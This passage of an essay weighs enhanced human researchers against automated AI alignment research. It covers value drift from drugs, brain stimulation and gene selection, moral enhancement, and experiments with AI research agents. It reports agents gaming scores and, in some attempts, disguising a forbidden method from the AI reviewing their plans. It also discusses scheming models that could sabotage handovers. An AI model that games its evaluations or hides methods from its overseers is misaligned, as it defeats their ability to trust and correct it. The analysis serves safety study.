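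The size of *d* depends on how the values might change. A treatment could disturb a person's motives directly, or better reasoning could lead them to new moral conclusions. The people treated might have had unusual values to begin with, and power and isolation might also change their values afterwards.

### Side effects on motivation

A change in values caused by a side effect is an error, because the person has learned nothing that would justify it. Some medical treatments already cause such changes. Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical involved in both movement and reward. Drugs called dopamine agonists imitate dopamine, and some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop or seek sex compulsively.

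In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported on 3,090 patients with Parkinson's disease at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. About 17 percent of those taking a dopamine agonist had at least one impulse control disorder, compared with 7 percent of the others. In 2018 Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues, who had followed 411 patients, estimated that about half of those who had ever taken an agonist developed such a disorder within five years, compared with 12 percent of those who never had. The behaviour tended to fade once patients stopped taking the drug, which suggests that the drugs were responsible, although neither study assigned them at random.

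These patients wanted new things although nobody had meant to change what they wanted. That is a serious warning about any drug, implant or edit that affects the brain's reward system. It is much weaker evidence about choosing genes before birth, and the percentages do not apply to any method of enhancement, because these drugs act directly on the reward system and the patients already had a brain disease.

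Deep brain stimulation is a closer parallel to implants. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain that deliver small electric currents, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. In 2015 Lewis and colleagues published interviews with fewer than thirty patients and their caregivers. A year after surgery, about a quarter of the patients thought their personality had changed, compared with 44 percent of the caregivers. The sample is small, and Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argued in 2018 that ethicists had drawn large conclusions about personality change from limited and inconclusive evidence. Still, the gap between patients and caregivers is what one would expect if people often fail to notice changes in themselves.

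Dutch doctors described a harder case in 2004. Stimulation allowed a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease to move again but made him manic, and without it he was clear-headed but bedridden. The doctors switched the device off and asked him to choose. He chose to have it on and to live in a psychiatric hospital. Switching it off let the doctors ask the man as he had been before stimulation, which would not be possible with a researcher whose enhancement was genetic.

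For genetic methods, the most relevant evidence is the genetic correlation, which measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how far the variants that raise one trait also raise another. In a 2018 study of about 270,000 people, Jeanne Savage and colleagues found that intelligence had a genetic correlation of roughly −0.35 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, −0.2 with schizophrenia and 0.25 with autism. Having one of these conditions doesn't mean having bad values, but the figures can be used to estimate how far strong selection for intelligence might move a trait that nobody meant to change.

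Benson-Tilsen estimates that a strong genetic method could add 50 IQ points. If genes explain 70 percent of the variation in IQ, this would raise the genetic part of intelligence by about four of its standard deviations. If that part has a correlation of 0.25 with the genetic tendency towards autism, the genetic tendency would rise by 4 × 0.25, or one standard deviation. If genes account for about 80 percent of the overall tendency, autism would affect about one in eight people enhanced this way, compared with one person in fifty now.

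Researchers know about this correlation, so a laboratory could prevent the effect by also selecting against the tendency. They know far less about the genetics of moral traits. If intelligence had a genetic correlation of −0.1 with concern for strangers, hardly anyone would notice, but the same selection would lower the genetic part of that concern by 0.4 standard deviations. The correlation could just as well be positive. The calculation also assumes that correlations measured in ordinary people would hold for genomes unlike any that have existed, which nobody has tested.

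### Changes of mind through better reasoning

Better reasoning could also lead people to values they would once have rejected, and this might be an improvement. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky proposed that a Friendly AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He illustrated this with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. If Fred learned this, he would ask for box B, and nobody would say his values had changed.

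In a harder example, Fred has decided to kill Steve because he hates him, but gives a made-up reason, that Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, he would be horrified at what he had once planned. Yudkowsky calls what people are "human" and what they wish they were "humane". If enhancement moved researchers from human to humane, it would change them in a direction they had wanted.

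Yudkowsky classifies such changes by how hard it would be to explain them to the earlier self. A person would readily accept a short-distance change once it was explained. They would accept a medium-distance change only after long education and argument, and a long-distance change would be incomprehensible to them. He trusts more distant changes less, particularly as reasons to do something rather than to refrain from it. For example, if people's unimaginably distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for no reason anyone today could understand, he thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason not to destroy existing cheesecakes.

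The same rule would suit enhanced researchers. Other people could reasonably stop a project because the researchers thought it too dangerous, even without following the argument, but they should demand an explanation they could follow if the researchers concluded that a superintelligence should pursue some strange new aim. Yudkowsky is stricter about people acting on behalf of others. He thinks they should not go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because they are bad at guessing and too fond of running other people's lives. Enhanced researchers might guess better, but they could still have that fondness.

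A rule this strict would also block moral progress. Yudkowsky asks how Americans of 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Some would have been horrified by the end of slavery, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He expects any good future to include something that would horrify people today. If so, disapproval from the people who authorised the researchers would not prove that the researchers' values had gone wrong.

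One can at least ask where a new value came from. The Parkinson's patients' compulsions came from a drug and tended to fade without it, whereas the case against slavery consists of facts and arguments that anyone can examine. It is harder to judge a new value when an enhanced researcher reasons carefully from widely accepted principles to a conclusion that almost nobody accepts, such as that creating vast numbers of happy new beings matters more than keeping existing people alive. Philosophers already disagree about whether that conclusion would be an error.

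Knowledge can create new concerns as well as correct mistakes about old ones. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical game behaves on a very large board. What someone would want if they knew more may therefore depend on what they learn and in what order. Yudkowsky accepts something like this, since he expects that Fred would probably write different AIs depending on the course of his education.

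In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts modest enhancement but opposes radical enhancement, which would raise human abilities far beyond anything now possible. He argues that many experiences are valuable only for beings of a certain kind, so radically enhanced people might lose what makes human life worthwhile to humans. In a 2013 article he added that enhancement might produce beings with a higher moral status than ordinary people. These beings might be justified in sacrificing ordinary people for their own benefit, so even correct moral reasoning on their part could harm everyone else.

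Agar's argument applies more clearly to Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations than to researchers slightly more able than Einstein or von Neumann, both of whom enjoyed and cared about recognisably human things. It also leaves open whether people with different interests could still respect everyone else's. Adults do not share a small child's interests, but most protect the child's chance to pursue them.

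The researchers could also keep their own values out of the design. Under Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, the AI would work out what humanity as a whole would want, and its programmers would get no larger vote than anyone else. A change in the researchers' personal tastes would matter much less. But they would still choose how the AI extrapolated people's wishes, and Yudkowsky admits that different starting points might lead to different results. They would also have to keep wanting to follow their instructions.

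### Who would become enhanced, and how others would treat them

Even if enhancement changed nobody's values, the people who were enhanced might not be typical. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that the first people to use a controversial technology may be unusually reckless, selfish or sure of themselves. Parents who used it might be keen to enlist their children in a cause. Governments that forced people to use enhancement might also force them to work on AI. For the people who authorised the plan, an atypical group would be an error, because its values would differ from theirs without anyone having discovered anything. Making the technology legal, cheap and normal would reduce the problem, because its users would then be more typical.

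How others treat enhanced people could also change them. Benson-Tilsen fears that persecution would make some of them antisocial or nihilistic. People who were always the cleverest in the room might also trust their own judgment too much about when it is acceptable to break a rule. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* he suspects that something similar already happens to some gifted children, whom schools stifle and classmates bully. They may notice sooner than others that adults break the rules they claim to follow, and lose faith in society. Children without peers may also come to prefer powerful projects they can do alone and without permission, such as AI. He calls these ideas speculative and says that such experiences could drive 4 percent of gifted children into AI, or 40 percent.

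Large groups of enhanced children would at least have one another for company, which might matter for their values as well as their happiness. Yudkowsky did not want his AI to extrapolate who someone would become by making all their decisions alone in a padded cell, because people become kinder partly through dealing with one another. An isolated genius would be uncomfortably similar to that person.

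Power can also bring out values that were there all along. *In praise of hybrid AI* (Wood, 2010) retells the plot of the film *Forbidden Planet*, in which an alien race, the Krell, build a machine that turns their thoughts into reality. The machine also acts on their unconscious hatred, and they die in a single night. Wood draws on the film and on discussions of AI to warn that greater intelligence might strengthen hostile feelings that people normally suppress, or lead them to push a sensible principle to a disastrous extreme. The film describes a risk that tests of a person's character before enhancement could miss, though as fiction it is not evidence that the risk is real.

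### Cognitive enhancement without moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that greater ability would be dangerous even if everyone's values stayed the same. Their 2011 paper, *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, defends this argument against critics. It begins by claiming that it is easier to do great harm than an equal amount of good. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but very few ever get the chance to save as many. The World Health Organization took ten years to eradicate smallpox, but people who released the virus in major airports could start a global epidemic much faster.

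Persson and Savulescu argue that cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so put more destructive technology into more hands. This would be dangerous even if only a tiny fraction of people were immoral enough to use it. They conclude that cognitive enhancement makes the world more dangerous in this respect until moral enhancement is also available. Moral enhancement means strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, including by biological means, which they thought were probably a long way off. They do not want to stop cognitive enhancement in the meantime, because scientists may need it to discover how moral enhancement could work.

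The argument about a tiny fraction is strongest if enhancement is open to everyone, as Benson-Tilsen wants. It is weaker if only a small team of carefully chosen adults is enhanced, though that team would have access to the most powerful technology of all.

The philosopher John Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, also doubt that anyone can separate the two, because some moral goods are essential to thinking well. If they are right, more intelligent researchers would tend to be somewhat better people. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that putting moral enhancement first would delay moral enhancement itself, because research on it depends on cognitive progress.

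Wanting to do right is also different from knowing what is right. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) discusses the distinction between improving people's morality and merely making them more motivated to be moral. A treatment that only strengthened motivation would make someone with mistaken principles more determined to act on them. In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Sparrow objects that the term "moral enhancement" assumes a disputed account of what it is to act morally. He argues that, on that account, alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana can also make people more moral.

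His objection is especially serious for the designers of a superintelligence, because whoever chose which of the designers' moral feelings to strengthen would indirectly influence the AI's goals. Moral enhancement could therefore move the dispute about values to an earlier stage without settling it.

### Whether humans come "pre-aligned"

Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely on moral enhancement, because they think people come "pre-aligned", with the same basic social motives at every level of intelligence. Enhanced researchers would still have a human brain architecture. They argue in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that an AI, by contrast, differs enormously from people in how it thinks and what motivates it, even if it has learned to sound like them.

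Research on personality supports part of this. In 2022 Jeromy Anglim and colleagues combined studies of more than 160,000 people. Intelligence had a correlation of 0.20 with openness to new ideas and experiences, and almost none with agreeableness, the trait that includes kindness and trust. The result gives no reason to expect enhancement to make anyone kinder, though hardly any of those people can have been more than four standard deviations above the mean in intelligence.

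Intelligent people do cooperate more under some conditions. In experiments published in 2019, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos grouped participants by their scores on an abstract reasoning test and had them play repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, within their own group. After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another with the same partner, so a game lasted four rounds on average. At first, the groups cooperated about equally often. With practice, the higher-scoring groups came close to full cooperation, while cooperation in the lower-scoring groups declined.

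When the chance of another round was only 50 percent, the difference between the groups disappeared. This suggests that the more intelligent players were better at seeing when cooperation would benefit them, rather than kinder. The experiment is encouraging about how well enhanced researchers would work together from day to day, but much less so about how they would act when ready to switch on a superintelligence, since whoever controlled it might never need anyone's cooperation again.

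People with the same brain architecture can also have very different characters, as saints and murderers do. Much therefore depends on Yudkowsky and Soares's three conditions: altruistic candidates, slow enhancement and a well-designed institution.

Adults leave some evidence of their altruism. An institution could look for people who had made large sacrifices for others over many years, and could interview those who knew them best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one candidate in a hundred would abuse the position. An unscreened team of 100 would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one such person. Screening that caught nine in ten of them would reduce this to about 10 percent. However, no known test is that accurate, and people who want power have a strong incentive to appear altruistic.

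Nobody could make the same judgement about an embryo, and children are also hard to judge. In 2000 Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 studies that had measured people's personality traits more than once. Over about seven years, the correlation between the two measurements was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the student years and 0.64 around the age of 30. The childhood figure means the first measurement explains less than 10 percent of the differences in the second. An institution could instead wait until enhanced children had grown up and recruit those with the best records. This would meet the condition for the team but not for the other enhanced adults.

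Slow enhancement gives people time to notice trouble, but their values could still drift gradually. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* discusses a variant of the Gandhi story in which he is offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less opposed to murder. He might accept and do a great deal of good with the money, but each pill would leave him with slightly less reason to refuse the next. The essay proposes choosing a clear stopping point in advance and committing to it. For enhancement, this means comparing people at every stage with the original population, not just with the stage before.

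Going slowly would make value change easier to detect, but with genetic methods it would mean keeping AI halted for about 21 more years while a first, slightly enhanced generation grew up.

The institution would have to supervise people more able than their supervisors. Yudkowsky faced a similar problem in 2004, when he considered appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the outcome an AI would bring about and answer only yes or no. He thought it wrong for programmers to steer such an AI to suit themselves, but acceptable to switch it off. A panel of unenhanced people could have the same limited power to approve or reject enhanced researchers' projects. The panel would stop many bad projects, but it might be talked into approving one or reject a real moral advance because it was unfamiliar.

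Everyone else's values would also change during the thirty years or more between the decision to enhance people and the completion of their work. Benson-Tilsen also suggests that people without enhancement might come to feel they had no say in the future, and might then change their values or stop having any. By the time the researchers finished, the public might no longer agree with those who had authorised them, and somebody would have to decide whose approval counted.

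### Why emulation ranks worst

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen considers the risk of value change much higher for whole brain emulation than for any other method. The other methods alter a normal human brain, while an emulation has to recreate one from scratch. The structures beneath the brain's outer layer strongly influence what people value, and they would be harder to model than the outer layer because they are more varied. Engineers would fill gaps in the scan with whatever seemed to work. If they judged this by how well the emulation solved problems, they could produce a brilliant mind with distorted feelings.

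The methods also differ in how easily people could detect and undo a change.

| Method | What it leaves unchanged | Is there an earlier self to compare? | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing or editing genes before birth | An ordinary childhood, if others allow it | No | No |
| Editing genes or adding neurons in adults | Most of a developed brain | Yes | Probably not |
| Implants and links between brains | Nearly all of the brain's own tissue | Yes | Partly, by switching them off |
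| Whole brain emulation | Only what the scan and the model capture | Yes, in records and perhaps in person | Yes, by restoring a saved copy |

Emulation is the method most likely to distort a person's values, but it would also allow the best tests. Researchers could run the same emulation with and without a change and compare its choices, although this might mean experimenting on a conscious person. By contrast, a child whose genes were chosen before birth has no earlier self to compare with, but grows up among other people, as all humans with ordinary values have done. Benson-Tilsen suggests that parents could also select for exceptional health and sanity.

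Wood quotes Anders Sandberg's report of an October 2009 workshop, where a group of researchers largely agreed that emulated people had a better chance than AI of leading to a future friendly to humans. The workshop was comparing emulations with AI designed from scratch, while Benson-Tilsen compares them with other ways of enhancing people. The two views are compatible, because a distorted copy of a human mind may still be much closer to human values than a machine that never had them.

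### Whether introspection would keep values stable

The LessWrong post *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* (2026) is more optimistic that values can stay stable through large changes. It proposes making people superintelligent by connecting their brains to computers, which is far more enhancement than Yudkowsky and Soares want. The author argues that people can control how their own values drift much better than AI companies can control future AIs, because people have some access to their own minds. In the author's view, as people became more intelligent and learned more neuroscience and evolutionary psychology, they would understand their motives better and could correct unwanted changes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's idea, is likewise about what people would want if they knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control.

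The post also argues that many of the ways a mind can go wrong would make it less dangerous. It mentions a patient with an electrode in her brain who neglected everything else to keep stimulating herself. The story resembles a 1986 case report about a woman being treated for chronic pain. Someone that preoccupied would not be building a superintelligence. But the author admits that other changes, such as caring less about people outside one's own group, would leave a person fully capable.

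Experiments suggest that introspection is weak protection at ordinary levels of intelligence. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people to rate moral statements on a form, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of the statements. When the participants went back over their answers, 69 percent accepted at least one reversed position as their own, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just marked. The study tested survey opinions rather than people's deepest values. Greater intelligence might improve introspection, but nobody has shown that it does, and it might also make people better at defending positions they never held.

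The post suggests choosing people with long records of helping others and great self-insight, and enhancing them in groups so that nobody became isolated or developed strange ideas alone. A commenter thought it more important that candidates had kept promises that required sacrifice when they expected no reward. The commenter argued that kind people without a specific commitment to existing people could come to believe that those people's matter and energy would be better used for other beings. The author doubted this, because killing people would be unkind to most of them.

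The commenter also doubted that there was any formula for becoming more capable while staying the same person. People would have to think carefully about each step, make small changes, and leave an earlier version of themselves in place with the power to undo the changes. Only an emulation could literally leave an earlier version in place. The commenter compared the problem to staying in love over many years, but said that couples grow together, while an enhanced person would have to stay committed to people who had not grown with them.

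Promise-keeping would address the original objection more directly than stable values would, because researchers who had promised to build what the public authorised could keep their word even if they changed their minds about a great deal. The author agreed that commitment mattered but had no principled way to select for it, and could name only Yudkowsky as someone who had clearly shown it.

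## 2026: Whether AI systems could do the work instead

The main alternative to enhancement is a proposal to have AI solve the alignment problem. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work. Developers start with AI agents that do not scheme, meaning they do not covertly pursue their own aims. These agents and human researchers work out how to align a slightly more capable successor, then estimate the probability that it will not scheme. If the probability is high enough, the successor joins the research on the next model, and people leave more of the work to AI each time.

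In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to do this work would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Either objection could hold without the other, since a harmless AI might make proposals that nobody can judge, and a dangerous one might write a proof that anyone can verify.

### The case for a gradual handover

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets a first goal of building an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that this is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. People who could not build the superintelligence unaided might still be able to build the AI researcher, which could then help them build the superintelligence.

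Using AI systems instead works only if research of top human quality, done in far greater quantity and much faster, is enough. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that, since they want people a step or two beyond Einstein. Carlsmith allows that they may be right. In that case, he says, humanity should either never build a superintelligence or turn to enhanced humans, the option Yudkowsky and Soares would try first.

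People would not have to hand over everything at once. Carlsmith suggests that AI systems could run the whole research process while humans evaluate the results and step in only when they find a problem. Developers could also split the work among many limited systems and check each piece. In one such method, called debate, two AI systems argue about a claim until a person has to judge only one step of the argument.

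A team of AI agents can still behave worse than its members. In a study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. Risk also builds up over repeated handovers to new models. If each handover had an independent 95 percent chance of going well, the chance that ten in a row would all go well is only about 60 percent. At 99 percent each, it is about 90 percent. One failure could also cause later handovers to fail, because a scheming model would then be helping to judge its successors.

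### Automated researchers, enhanced people and pauses

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, also from 2025, Carlsmith compares automated researchers with enhanced people and with a global pause. He describes each developer as having a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build safely. The frontier must stay within the safety range. A pause stops the frontier from advancing, while alignment research extends the safety range, whether AI systems or people do it.

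Carlsmith supports careful work on enhancement, partly because enhanced people would have human motives by default. He worries that enhancement would require a longer pause than the world is likely to manage. Whole brain emulation could be an exception, because emulated researchers could run fast and in many copies, and AI might help to develop the technology. He would work towards several of these goals at once, but thinks it unwise to count on any alternative to automated research.

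### Answers that people can check

In 2026 AI systems solved problems that had defeated the best human researchers. In October an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a certain logic problem must grow exponentially with the problem's size. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a proof checked by the program Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859.

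Smarter humans are therefore no longer the only possible way to solve problems beyond today's researchers, at least when people can recognise a correct answer. The results also weaken the claim that an AI able to solve such problems would already be dangerous, because these systems outdid every living mathematician on particular problems without being able to overpower anyone. But alignment may require abilities closer to those needed for a takeover, such as predicting how other minds behave and when they deceive.

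The mathematical results are a much weaker answer to the objection about checking. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but someone has to write down the statement to be proved. Mathematicians have long agreed on how to state the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has a formula that means "this AI will be good for people". A correct proof of the wrong formula could give developers false confidence.

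How much AI can help therefore depends on how much of alignment research people can check. Carlsmith distinguishes work that aims to improve a score, such as how rarely a model lies on a fixed test, from normal science, in which people check a hypothesis by experiment or a theorem by proof. He counts much alignment research as normal science. The rest is conceptual, which means people can check it only by thinking about it. Whether a model that passes every test would stay safe once it could seize power is a conceptual question. Philosophy consists mostly of such questions, and humanity has a much poorer record of settling them than of settling questions in normal science.

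Carlsmith's answer is to automate the research that experiments and proofs can check, then use a huge amount of that automated research to develop better ways of checking the rest. For example, automated researchers could test how well AI assistance helps people judge work they do not fully understand. He is unsure how far such assistance can go. Helping ordinary online workers evaluate new research in string theory seems hard to him, and people judging a superintelligence's ideas might be in a similar position.

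### AI systems doing alignment research

The best results so far are on problems with a score. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 a small version of a central problem, which is how people can train an AI more capable than themselves. A weak language model played the human teacher and a stronger one the student. The score was

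(*P* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*),

where *P* is the student's performance after the weak model has taught it, *W* is the weak model's own performance, and *C* is the student's performance after training on correct answers. A score of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the poor teaching did no harm at all.

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000.

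The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, but another worked on mathematics but not coding. When the team tried one of the top ideas on a much larger model with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct, so a model could choose it without learning anything from its teacher.

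In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner 2026) reported a broader test on ten faults that AI models already show. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small model without making the model less capable. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents never saw the test questions, and nobody told them about a further test that checked whether the improvement was genuine.

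The best methods closed 82 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score for deception, but only 26 percent for sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user who is wrong. For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on the further test. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher.

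In a test close to the handover plan, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, this training closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is direct evidence that a weaker model can help align a stronger one. However, the early version had already had some training relevant to alignment, the difference in ability was small, and the test covered only ten known faults.

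The agents cheated in 2.4 percent of their 1,601 attempts. Usually they resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight attempts they tried to disguise a forbidden method from the AI that reviewed their plans. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues say that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring.

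### Work that depends on judgement

Both experiments relied on people to decide what to measure. Wen and colleagues expect that designing good tests will become the main bottleneck, and Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". AI systems are still bad at designing tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

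Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, tested models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models scored 65 percent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This is especially worrying for a plan that has AI systems judge one another's research.

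These weaknesses may not last. The best model in the November test, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82 percent. But Bowkis and colleagues think that greater ability would not be enough for tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Developers train an AI to produce work that people approve of, so on these tasks training removes only the errors people notice. AI agents may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model it was testing.

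Another danger is overcounting evidence from papers that share an assumption, and copies of one AI could write thousands of such papers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 50 percent chance of scheming, and that ten papers each report a result twice as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to 0.1 percent. But suppose all ten depend on the same assumption about how models work, which has a 10 percent chance of being false, and that if it is false, a scheming model would produce the same results as a safe one. The chance of scheming is then about 9 percent, and further papers based on that assumption would hardly lower it.

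Human researchers make this kind of mistake too, and enhanced ones might as well. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity changed physicists' minds. If researchers misjudge a powerful AI, they might not have time to correct the mistake. Geoffrey Irving, who argued against Yudkowsky in the August debate, is one of Bowkis's co-authors, so this warning does not come only from people who think present institutions can't solve alignment.

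All of these problems can arise even if the AI systems doing the research are honest. Scheming systems could also sabotage their work or withhold their best ideas. Carlsmith hopes that scheming will not arise in the systems people use, or that developers can detect and prevent it. He also considers getting good research out of scheming systems, but finds the prospect "quite scary".

### Months against decades

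METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months and now reaches up to 27 hours. If this continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in autumn 2028, before even the fastest genetic programme would have produced its first child.

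*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under different assumptions. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but an error that large would move the 2028 date by only about four months. Whether the trend applies to alignment is more uncertain. It describes tasks that METR can score, and an AI system that succeeds half the time is useful only if someone can tell when it has failed.

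AI is also speeding up capabilities research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, although the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an outside view, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) estimates the speed-up at about twofold. He considers METR's assessment strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

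Without a halt to AI development, AI systems are probably the only new source of help that could arrive in time, but they may help capabilities research more than alignment research. Capabilities research has clear scores and quick feedback, which the hardest alignment questions lack. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability. Bostrom expected human enhancement to help alignment more than capabilities.

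A government halt on new AI models would change the comparison. If existing models could still run, they would remain near their present level as researchers, cheap and good at tasks that can be scored. They could spend thirty years on the parts of alignment where results can be checked, while enhanced children grew up to work on the rest. But people could also use these models to look for better AI algorithms, so governments might have to restrict them too.

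AI could also help with enhancement. It could speed up the laboratory work behind genetic methods, but the children would still have to grow up, so AI would save much more time if it led to a treatment for adults or to whole brain emulation.

### Which helpers people could trust

| | AI systems | Genetically enhanced researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Training gives them motives that nobody fully understands, but developers can test and retrain them | They have human motives by default, but some may want power and nobody can retrain them |
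| Speed | They work now and improve within months | They start work in about thirty years |
| Number | Thousands of copies, at $4 to $22 an hour in the 2026 experiments | About fifty at Benson-Tilsen's target for every million enhanced children |
| Ease of checking | Good for proofs and scores, poor for judgements, and copies share one another's errors | Also poor for judgements, but their errors may be more familiar and less alike |

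Enhanced researchers' clearest advantage over AI systems is trust, but Carlsmith doubts that human motives would guarantee safety. He thinks people feel safe with one another largely because society limits what any individual can do. There is little historical evidence that people routinely refuse power when they have a good chance of seizing it. He would not assume that enhanced researchers were safe if they had the same opportunities to take over as an advanced AI. People also do not readily let others switch them off or change their goals, whereas developers can at least try to train an AI to accept both.

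Human motives therefore offer the most protection when the researchers are only modestly more capable than other people and no small group of them could take control. Other people could also follow more of the researchers' reasoning at that level. An institution could then have the researchers review the AI systems' judgements, and have the AI systems test any parts of the researchers' proposals that an experiment could settle.
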